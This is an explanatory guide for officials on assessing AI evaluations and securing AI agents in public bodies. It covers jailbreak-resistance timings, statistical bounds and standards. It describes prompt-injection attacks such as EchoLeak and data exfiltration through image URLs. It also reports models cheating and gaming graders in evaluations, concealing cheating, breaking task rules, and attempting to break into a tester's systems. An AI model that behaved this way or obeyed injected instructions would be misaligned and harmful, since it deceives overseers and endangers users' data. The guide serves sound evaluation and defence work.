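The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often measures resistance to jailbreaks by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, rather than by a success rate. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By December 2025, AISI had found one for every system it had tested.

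AISI's experts tested two leading models released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's, about 40 times as long. But developers guard against misuse in some subjects much better than in others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Someone who saw only the biology result would badly overestimate the model's protection against, say, fraud.

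A criminal with the same skill who lacked the testers' access would probably need more hours than these, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. For its tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI extensive inside access, including the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and switched off individual defences so that testers could examine the others.

Seven hours is still only one working day, which would not deter a state or a well-organised gang. Each measurement also comes from one team's attempt on one version of a system. The choice of team could easily explain a difference between five hours and six, though not a 40-fold difference.

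Expert time may also become a less informative measure as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Testers will probably need to report computing costs as well as hours of human work.

When a developer changes a closed model's safeguards in response to a jailbreak, the new version needs its own test. In spring 2026, AISI spent six hours finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*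 reports. British officials therefore had no independent measurement of the safeguards that customers would use.

OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external testing. To compare this claim with the six hours for GPT-5.5, officials would need to know how long skilled attackers spent on Astra, which subjects they targeted, and how much inside help they had.

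## Deciding whether a test result can be trusted

Before officials act on a test result, they have to decide how much to believe it. They should ask whether a success was genuine and how hard the testers tried before they reported a failure.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

The reasoning has four steps:

1. An attacker needs only one way of getting a model to do a task.
2. A genuine success shows that at least one way exists.
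3. A failure shows only that the tools, instructions and budget in that test did not work on that attempt.
4. Testers cannot try every combination, and attackers may later have better tools.

A test can prove that a model is able to do a task, but not that it is unable to. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In a public test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data outside the memory a program has set aside. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

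Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests of this kind can establish the minimum a model can do, but not the maximum. AISI took a similar view in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024, judging the science too young for a test to certify that a model is safe.

Taken literally, the argument would make every failed test worthless, and that goes too far. If a skilled team with plenty of time and computing power fails repeatedly, that is evidence against the ability, because a capable model would probably have succeeded at least once. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model can do the task, and *d* the probability that the team would draw out the ability if it existed. After a failed test, the probability that the model can do the task is

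*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that an AI model has a certain ability, and a team tests for it and finds nothing. If the team would detect the ability nine times in ten when it is present, the probability falls to 9%. If the team was hurried and would detect it only three times in ten, the probability falls only to 41%. Both teams would report "no successful attempts", so officials learn little from that result unless the report also describes the team's effort.

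Nobody knows *d*, but testers can estimate it roughly by checking how often their past tests missed abilities that other people later found in the same models.

Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this objection. To assess misuse, testers only have to find everything attackers could get a model to do, not everything it can do. A good team can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, especially if it can use a version without refusals or train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart thought the tests of 2024 fell well short of this standard.

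The objection is weaker when the attacker is a state with its own experts. It is weaker still for an open-weight model, because attackers have the same access as the testers and can keep trying for years. It also does not cover a model that acts harmfully on its own, since the model might use abilities that no tester drew out. A thorough test that fails to draw out a dangerous ability is therefore a reasonable argument for letting a company sell monitored access to the model for the next few months, but a poor one for publishing the weights, because nobody can take them back.

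### How much 12 runs can show

GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network at the time, in all 12 of its runs. That does not mean it would always succeed. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*<sup>12</sup>. The lowest rate that would produce such a streak at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 0.05<sup>1/12</sup> ≈ 0.78

A model that succeeds in all 12 test runs might still fail about one time in five. This figure comes from the one-sided 95% lower bound on the model's success rate. The method used to calculate the bound sets it above the true rate at most 5% of the time.

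The same calculation works for failures. If a model fails all 12 runs, the upper bound on its success rate is about 22%. That is not very reassuring, because attackers can usually try several targets.

| Runs | Lower bound if all succeed | Upper bound if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 12 | 78% | 22% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |
| 300 | 99% | 1% |

Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to show that a success rate is below 1%. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 a run on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $129,000 in model use.

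The bound also depends on which runs testers count. Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted twelfth run gives a lower bound of 76%, and counting it as a failure gives 66%. Leaving it out is reasonable here because EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes the fault as unrelated, but readers can judge an exclusion only if the testers list it.

These bounds account for random variation but not for mistakes in the test's design. AISI's set-up mistake gave the models extra access to Zero Energy's internal systems, and repeating the test 1,000 times would not have corrected for that.

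### Why one task tells little about others

The 78% applies only to Zero Energy. If AISI had picked that network at random from all British company networks to estimate what share of them the model could take over, it would have a sample of one. One success out of one gives a lower bound of 5% on that share, however many times the model repeats the attack. To get a bound of 78%, AISI would need to pick 12 networks at random and see the model take over every one. But AISI designed Zero Energy itself, so even the 5% has no firm basis.

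The same problem affects sets of tasks. Let *ρ* measure how alike the results are when a model repeats a task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If testers run *k* tasks *m* times each, their *km* runs are worth about

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs. With ten tasks, 20 runs of each and *ρ* = 0.5, the 200 runs are worth only 19. Doubling the runs of each task barely changes this, but doubling the number of tasks raises it to 38. Testers who have already run each task several times should therefore usually spend their next money on new tasks, even though these take experts much longer to prepare.

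The new tasks also need to be varied. AISI found in 2024 that models' performance differed greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge how much a model could help an attacker in another.

### Contamination and cheating

If a model has seen the answers in training, its score will be too high, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench. An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. CAISI searched its old records and found that agents had downloaded walkthroughs for hacking challenges and newer versions of programs with the fault already fixed.

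Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* distinguishes this from grader gaming, in which the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. On one CAISI test, agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but some flooded the server until it crashed, and the scorer counted this as a success. At least 4.8% of the records for that test contained a success obtained this way. For the other kinds of cheating that CAISI measured, the figure was between 0.1% and 0.3%.

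Attempts to cheat are more common than successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers hacking tasks with rules about which systems the model may attack. Every model broke the rules in some runs without being prompted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because the AI monitor that searched the records may have missed cases. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

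Undetected cheating makes a score too high, but testers who detect it still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon for software tasks, at a 50% success rate, depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

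| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. But leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

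Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't solve the problem, because models did not reliably admit to cheating in AISI's experiments. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI therefore has people review the records for all the capability results it publishes. It knows of no cheating that has inflated those results, but it cannot rule out cheating that its reviewers missed.

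Newer models may cheat less. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from Gray Swan, the company behind the hijacking competition. Gray Swan ran every variant of 25 scenarios five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates are not comparable with those from AISI's hacking tasks, because the scenarios are different. In September, AISI had found that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did.

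METR has also warned that a large fall in visible misbehaviour could mean models have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating rate is good news only if the testers also looked for well-hidden cheating.

### Scorers, set-ups and simulations

Scorers can make mistakes even when the model is honest. Suppose an automatic scorer rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A weak model that is right 2% of the time will score 6.7%, more than three times its true rate. A strong model that is right 90% of the time will score only 81.5%. This scorer therefore overstates the ability of weak models and understates that of strong ones. Evaluators can estimate both error rates by marking a sample of answers by hand.

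Some scoring systems are also easy to fool. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a program to exploit weaknesses in eight public tests for agents. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the program scored 100% on six tests, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving a single task. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence unless someone has read the records of what the model did, though this does not show that real models got their scores the same way.

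Set-up faults can also raise or lower a score. Extra access, as on Zero Energy, makes a task easier, while a missing program or a wrong setting makes it harder and sometimes impossible. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. If AISI had looked only at the score, it would have recorded an ordinary failure.

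A test stops showing progress once every leading model passes it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI built a series of harder networks after a model completed The Last Ones. Success rates on Zero Energy already do not distinguish the two Astra models, but their run times and costs still differ, so testers can compare the best models on those measures for a while.

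Simulated networks lack defenders, which makes an attack easier, but they also lack real users, which leaves fewer ways in. Unless evaluators measure how far these effects offset each other, they cannot use the success rate on a simulated network to estimate the success rate against real ones.

Making a test more realistic can create other problems. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in the tests where Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations, because a human attacker would have had it. But internet access also lets an agent look up answers and harm outsiders.

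Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are in a test.

Most of these errors are easier to find after a successful attack than after a failed one. Testers can repeat the recorded steps of a successful attack to check that they work. After a failure, they can look for a broken tool or a refusal, but the record won't contain the approach that would have worked.

### A checklist for reading a test report

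The joint American and British report on OpenAI's o1 model, US AISI (2024), has separate sections on the design of the agent, the number of attempts and their cost, the uncertainty of the results and the review of transcripts. Officials can look for similar details in any report.

| Check | What to look for | How to use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The exact version, the test dates and the company that hosted the model | If customers use a different version, ask for a repeat of the most important tests |
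| Safeguards | Which refusals, filters and monitoring were on | With safeguards off, the result shows what someone who got past them could do; with them on, what an ordinary customer could do |
| Budget | Tokens, time and money for each run, and whether success was still rising at the limit | If it was still rising, treat the score as a minimum |
| Number of runs | Runs of each task, the number of different tasks, and any excluded runs with the reasons | Use the table of bounds above for a task with only successes or only failures |
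| Human baseline | Who the people were, how long they had and which tools they could use | Without a baseline, do not call a score high or low |
| Who checked the records | Whether people or a program read them, what share they read, and whether this included successes | If nobody read the successes, some may be the result of cheating |
| What the report leaves out | Missing tests, results or methods, and who could demand changes before publication | Ask whether a cleared official can see the missing parts |

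METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of how to answer the last question. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

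Few reports will contain every item, and a missing one is a reason to contact the testers rather than discard the result. An official with time for only one question should ask about the budget if the model failed, or who read the records if it succeeded.

### What the institutes agreed in 2026

In February 2026 an international network of government testing bodies, including AISI and CAISI, published eight points of agreement, which appear in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test to match. They should check their results for faults, for example by analysing transcripts, and give margins of error. Their report should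 describe each test separately and present the main findings in a way non-specialists can understand. Testers should also consider other languages and cultures, where safeguards may work differently.

In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US agency called this consensus "preliminary". Most of the points are general enough that few testers would object to them. The institutes left harder questions open:

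- whether every test needs a theory of how the ability could lead to real harm
- what testers should do first when money and staff are short
- how much they should publish about dangerous abilities
- how far reports should follow a fixed template
- how to test a whole AI system, not just the model inside it.

The question about publication limits the agreement on repeatable methods, because outsiders cannot repeat a test whose tasks are secret.

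In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside testers who use existing question sets with automatic marking. The network recommends splitting the questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for improving the testers' instructions and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. It also advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores, which can reveal hosting faults.

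The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, trials with people, or how to interpret results. It leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other publications, though many of its recommendations apply to agents too. A government that followed the guidance closely would run better question sets but would still need its own rules for tests like Zero Energy and the hijacking competition.

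Three members of the network have published their own answers to some of the open questions, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about hazardous test data and working jailbreaks. Singapore's recommends testing the whole system in a realistic environment and judging both its results and how it reached them. France's advises testers with few resources to ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with quick tests and go deeper only if these find something. The network plans to work on guidance for testing agents next.

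## Assessing the AI systems that public bodies use

Most public bodies buy or build AI tools, such as email assistants and chatbots, and have to decide whether it is safe to connect them to their own data. They will never test a frontier model themselves, and outside tests of the underlying model help only partly, because much of the risk depends on what the public body lets the system read and do.

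Three sets of official guidance cover this work. NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, the companion to the Irish agency's 2026 risk assessment, consists mainly of questions for each stage of a system's life. The UK government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* in September 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which deals only with agents, with cyber agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

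| | Ireland | UK toolkit | Five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cyber security of any AI system | Nine kinds of risk, one of which is security | Security of agents |
| Method | Questions under seven principles | Questions, then a score for each risk | Lists of risks and controls |
| Sensitive work | Acceptable with controls that match the risk | Depends on the department's appetite for risk | Not suitable for agents |
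| After a model update | Retest before the new version goes live | Consider reassessing the risks | Evaluate continuously |

All three recommend clear responsibility for each system, human oversight and repeated assessment. They also treat AI security as part of ordinary cyber security, so a department can reuse much of the evidence it already collects.

The five-country advice and the UK toolkit differ most on sensitive work. A benefits agency's inbox is full of medical and financial details, so the five-country advice, taken literally, rules out using an AI agent there. Under the UK toolkit, a department with an "eager" appetite for security risk may accept the threat of hijacking. Britain's NCSC had co-written the stricter five-country advice four months before the toolkit. Neither document is binding, but a department that uses an agent for such work should record why it departed from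 the stricter advice and who accepted the risk.

### Finding the AI already in use

The first step is to list every AI system in use, including those nobody approved. In a survey for its risk assessment, NCSC-IE found that more than 90% of respondents were worried about "shadow AI", the use of unauthorised AI tools for work. Only 12 of the 77 people it contacted replied, and the question was about concern, so the survey does not show how common shadow AI is.

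Public bodies can start by asking staff which AI tools they use, but some will not admit to breaking a rule. IT teams can also search network records for known AI services, check which outside applications have access to staff accounts, and look for AI features that suppliers have added to existing software. In one of NCSC-IE's worked examples, a department of 500 people checks for unapproved tools every month. It has also approved an AI assistant, partly to draw staff away from those tools. If a department bans tools without offering an alternative, staff might just use them on personal phones, where the department cannot see it.

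Each entry in the list needs to name an owner, the model and its version, the data and software it connects to, and the supplier. It should also name the company that provides the supplier's model, because a change at that company can affect several of the department's systems at once.

### Mapping what each system can read and do

The department then records what data each system can read, who can supply text to it, and what actions it can take. The assistant in NCSC-IE's example receives only what staff type, paste or upload. But a document from outside may contain hidden instructions, so staff have to inspect its full contents before they upload it.

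An agent connected to an inbox is more exposed because anyone can send it text. NCSC-IE describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot discovered in 2025. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a user's question, it collected private information from earlier chats and sent it to the attacker's servers. The user did not have to click on anything.

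This kind of theft is possible only when an AI system can access private data, read text from an outsider and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities stops it, and the ability to send data out is often the easiest to remove.

The map should show the rights a system actually has, which may be wider than those in the design. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can use the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent at work. The organisation checked permissions only at launch, whereas the agencies recommend checking them at every request.

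### Asking the supplier for evidence

Security requirements belong in the tender, since a department has much less bargaining power once it has chosen a supplier. NCSC-IE suggests asking for a bill of materials, a record of how quickly the supplier fixes flaws, and independent assurance reports. The contract should set deadlines for reporting incidents and limit the use of the department's data for training.

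For an agent, the department should also ask for the attack success rate and the test conditions behind it. The tests need to cover the product with the tools and permissions the department plans to use.

### Testing before launch

NCSC-IE advises departments to write down the results they require before testing starts, which makes it harder to lower the standard when a launch date is close. The tests should cover ordinary work, unusual cases and attacks, and staff should practise switching the system off. Departments also need test messages that resemble their own correspondence.

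Even if 100 hostile test messages all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as the 3% upper bound given earlier. At that rate, if an agent received one such message a day, about 11 would succeed each year. The five-country guidance also warns that methods for evaluating agents are immature and may miss critical problems. Passing such tests is therefore a poor reason to give an agent permissions it does not need.

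### Conditions, monitoring and retesting

If the system passes, the department decides which actions to allow without approval, which need a person's approval and which to forbid. The five-country guidance recommends human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as sending data out of the network or deleting important records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions these are, because a hijacked agent could otherwise decide that its next action needs no approval.

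Such limits are useful even without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. After this incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

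Launching in stages limits the damage from anything the tests missed. NCSC-IE's example department runs a four-week pilot with a small group, then reviews its logs every month and checks that no update has reset the setting that stops the supplier from training on the department's data. The department also needs automatic alerts for an agent that can send data out, because a leak could continue for weeks between monthly reviews. The agent should not have permission to alter its own logs.

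A model update can make earlier assurance invalid. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, suspended its chatbot, Tessa, because it gave harmful dieting advice after moving to generative AI. NCSC-IE attributes the harmful advice to too little testing and risk assessment after the change.

The department should therefore rerun its test messages, along with some new attacks, before staff use a new version and after changes to the system's instructions or tools. For a hosted model, the contract has to require notice of updates and let the department stay on the old version while it tests.

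### A worked example: an agent that reads a benefits agency's email

The figures in this example are illustrative. An agent reads 10,000 messages a day for a benefits agency, opens the relevant case files and drafts replies. One message a day is hostile, and 2% of hostile messages succeed, meaning that the agent tries to do what the hidden instructions ask. The expected number of successes is

1 × 0.02 × 365 = 7.3 a year

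The 2% rate is within the range of 0.5% to 8.5% from the hijacking competition described earlier. The agency would expect about two successful attacks a year at 0.5% and about 31 at 8.5%.

Suppose the agent can send email to any address, and each successful attack leaks the records of 10,000 claimants. If every leaked record costs the agency £50 in investigation, notification and compensation, one successful attack costs £500,000. The agency then stops the agent from sending anything outside. Hostile messages still arrive and the model is just as easy to fool, but a hijacked agent can now only misfile messages or write misleading drafts. Suppose repairing this damage costs £2,000 per successful attack.

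| | Can send data outside | Cannot send data outside |
|---|---|---|
| Successes a year | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Cost of one success | £500,000 | £2,000 |
| Expected cost a year | £3.65 million | £14,600 |

The expected cost falls by a factor of 250 without improving the model. To get the same reduction by making the model harder to fool, the agency would have to cut the success rate from 2% to 0.008%, which would be very hard to do and even harder to verify.

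The agency has to block every route the agent could use to send data out, not just email. For example, an agent that can load a picture from the web can leak data by putting it in the picture's web address. The block has to be in the network or the account's permissions, because a hijacked agent may ignore an instruction not to send data. Allowing the agent to reply only to the sender doesn't help, because the attacker is the sender and would receive the data.

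The £2,000 figure also depends on the agent's other permissions. If the agent could change claimants' bank details, an attacker could redirect payments without taking any data out. A misleading summary might lead a caseworker to make the same change, so staff would still need to confirm new bank details with the claimant.

The restriction means that someone has to send the replies. If staff spend 30 seconds checking each of 10,000 drafts a day, the checking takes 83 hours, or the work of about 11 full-time employees. People who approve drafts all day may also stop reading them carefully. The agency could instead let separate software send a few fixed replies that contain no text from the agent, such as "we have received your form".

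### Where the likelihood-times-impact score hides the risk

The UK government's toolkit scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A likelihood below 5% scores 1, and one above 80% scores 5. The toolkit does not specify the period these percentages cover, and the choice of period greatly affects the email agent's score.

| Period | Chance of at least one success | Likelihood score | Risk score if one success costs £500,000 |
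|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 2% | 1 | 4 |
| One week | 13% | 2 | 8 |
| One month | 45% | 3 | 12 |
| Two months | 70% | 4 | 16 |
| One year | Over 99.9% | 5 | 20 |

Two careful officials could therefore give the same agent scores of 4 and 20. Scoring every risk over one year would fix this, but other problems would remain.

The score does not count repeated events. If hostile messages rose from one to ten a day, the agency would expect 73 to succeed each year, but the score would stay at 20 because the likelihood is already at its maximum. The impact scale also has a maximum, so losses of £1.1 million and £500 million both score 5.

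Removing the email agent's permission to send data outside the agency lowers its yearly risk score from 20 to 5, but its expected cost falls by a much larger proportion. Suppose there is also a 4% chance each year that an attacker takes the agency's whole database, at a cost of £100 million. That risk scores 5 (likelihood 1 × impact 5), the same as the restricted email agent (5 × 1), but its expected cost is £4 million a year, compared with £14,600 for the agent.

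The score is still a quick way to sort a long list of risks. For any agent, the department should also record the expected number of successful attacks a year, the worst loss from one attack and the permission that makes that loss possible. The five-country guidance adds a useful third factor, whether the action can be reversed. The only security entry in the toolkit's list of suggested treatments does not mention reducing permissions, the most effective measure in this example.

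### What the standards require

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard with 13 principles. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and the AI Standards Hub suggests using it as a common baseline in procurement. In its provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The table lists some of the provisions for organisations that deploy AI systems, with evidence an assessor could ask for.

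| Provision | Strength | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of AI assets and their connections | Shall | A dated list that matches a fresh search |
| Grant only the permissions the system needs | Shall | The live account's rights, exported that day |
| Assess outside suppliers | Shall | The completed assessment and any unresolved concerns |
| Re-run evaluations on released models before use | Shall | Results that name the model version |
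| Use independent security testers | Should | Their report and the fixes that followed |
| Log system and user actions | Shall | Complete records for a day the assessor picks |
| Analyse the logs | Should | Past alerts and what staff did about them |

A department can therefore meet the requirements even if nobody reads its logs. Repeating security tests after a major update is also only a recommendation, and it applies to developers. A department that wants a supplier to review logs or repeat these tests should put that in the contract.

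NIST's control overlays are based on Special Publication 800-53, an existing catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. Each overlay selects the controls that matter for a particular use and explains how to apply them. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, including one for single agents. Two existing controls, least privilege and limits on where information may flow, are especially relevant to the email agent. Under NIST's usual method, assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the control itself. To test the limits on information flow, they could instruct the agent to email a harmless file to an outside address and check whether the network blocks it. Agencies should check which overlays are final before they cite one in a contract.

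Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but it covers only high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems with an appropriate level of cyber security and make them resist attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance. This duty has been postponed along with the other high-risk rules, and will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that assesses claims would probably count as high-risk, but one that only sorts email probably would not.

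The main evidence of compliance with Article 15 will be the provider's technical documentation and declaration of conformity. Providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, so a department should also ask for the test results behind the declaration. Meeting ETSI's standard does not prove compliance with Article 15. According to NCSC-IE, two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are developing a separate standard for that purpose.

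### What a supplier's certificate does not show

Suppliers often answer security questions with a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI. A certificate shows that an auditor found such a system in place in the parts of the business that the audit covered. This is useful because a supplier with no procedure for handling incidents is unlikely to handle one well.

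The certificate does not show how often attackers can hijack the supplier's agent. One supplier might accept that attacks succeed in 2% of its tests, while another keeps working until the rate is 0.1%. Both could hold the same certificate, because the auditor checks that they assess and manage risk, not that they reach a particular result. The certificate also does not cover the permissions the department gives the agent, which made a 250-fold difference in the email example.

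The audit may also predate the current model. ETSI (2026) introduced a specification for continuous assessment in January, warning that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. A department should check the certificate's scope and date, then ask for test results on the product and version it is about to use.

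## Building a public testing team

A government that wants its own evidence about frontier models has to employ people who can test them. Most of the software is free, and the computing for some tests is cheap. The harder parts are hiring specialists whom AI companies also want and giving them a safe place to run agents that might attack real computers.

### The jobs in a testing team

Finding out whether an agent could take over a hospital's network takes more than expertise in AI.

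| Job | Main work | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | Connect models to tools and get their best performance | A badly set-up model fails, and officials mistake this for good news |
| Cyber specialists | Build simulated networks and check what agents did on them | The network is far too easy, or impossible to break into |
| Biologists and chemists | Write tasks, mark answers and try out protocols in a laboratory | Nobody can tell a workable protocol from a plausible mistake |
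| Statisticians | Decide how many tasks and runs a test needs, and calculate margins of error | The team reports differences between models that are due to chance |
| Security staff | Contain agents, and protect unreleased models and secret tests | An agent attacks outsiders, or a thief gets a model with its safeguards off |
| People with clearances | Read intelligence about real attackers and handle classified tests | The team simulates attacks that nobody is planning |
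| Policy officials | Turn results into advice | The results are correct, but nobody acts on them |
| Recruiters and operations staff | Find candidates, buy computing, and get buildings and software approved | Specialists spend months waiting for equipment |

In a small team, one person may do several of these jobs. For example, the AI Security Institute has advertised for threat modellers who can draw on both cyber security and machine-learning research, and explain their findings to technical researchers and policymakers.

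Turning results into advice takes skill too. A health minister can do little with the news that an agent took over a simulated network in all 12 runs. An official has to learn from the testers that the agent started inside the network and that nobody was defending it, then ask the national cyber agency which hospitals are similarly exposed. The official can then recommend, for example, funding to replace the oldest internet-facing machines by spring. The minister might think that no hospital can defend itself if the official leaves out the caveats, or that nothing needs doing if the official includes too many.

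At the AI Security Institute, a Strategy Unit does part of this work. It supports ministers directly and is meant to provide "friendly scrutiny" of whether the institute is having any effect, according to the institute's *Strategy Lead* job advert. Two equal co-leaders run the institute. The chief research officer sets the scientific direction, and the director is responsible for policy, national security and operations. This gives scientists real authority, though it could slow decisions when the two leaders disagree.

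Security clearance rules make it harder to use staff hired from abroad. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. However, AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* explains that the middle levels of British vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level at least ten. A Brazilian biologist who moved to London in January 2027 could therefore begin unclassified work after basic checks, but would usually have to wait until 2029 for mid-level clearance and 2037 for the highest. A testing body can partly avoid this problem by keeping most of its tests unclassified. It then needs a few cleared staff who can tell their colleagues which attacks to simulate without revealing the intelligence behind the choice.

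### How AISI grew

In June 2023 Britain's technology department had just one AI researcher, who advised the secretary of state. By May 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). It had recruited well-known scientists, including Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, to lead the research, and set up an advisory board that included the director of GCHQ. It also announced an office in San Francisco, to be closer to the people it wanted to hire.

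The new staff spent much of their time building tests, which took thousands of hours according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* (2024). AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year and had evaluated a total of more than 30 by the end of 2025, according to Beaumont's *Our 2025 year in review* (2025).

AISI's current size is less certain. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert, from June 2026, gives about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. Three months earlier, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* advert gave around 250. The institute may have shrunk, or the two adverts may count contractors and people on loan differently. The June figure is more useful because it separates out technical staff. It implies that AISI has nearly one person in policy, operations or security for every researcher or engineer. A government planning a team of 30 scientists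 should budget for these other staff too.

AISI could not have grown this fast under normal civil service hiring rules. British departments usually have to fill jobs through open competition, which can take months, while AI companies often take a week from application to first day. The law allows exceptions when the civil service needs them, and in 2024 AISI asked for some. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what happened next:

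1. The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, approved a class of jobs in advance, so that AISI did not need permission for each candidate.
2. It attached conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews.
3. AISI hired a small number of people this way and reported back.
4. The commission checked that AISI had met the conditions, then increased the number it could hire.

Without open competition, managers may hire their friends. The interviews reduce this risk, and the commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations, so another British testing body could build on it.

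### Pay and staff turnover

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a civil service salary plus a large "technical allowance". Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, which also lists the levels below. AISI contributes 28.97% of the base salary, excluding the allowance, to employees' pensions.

| Level | Total salary | Allowance included in it | Pension contribution |
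|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,900 |
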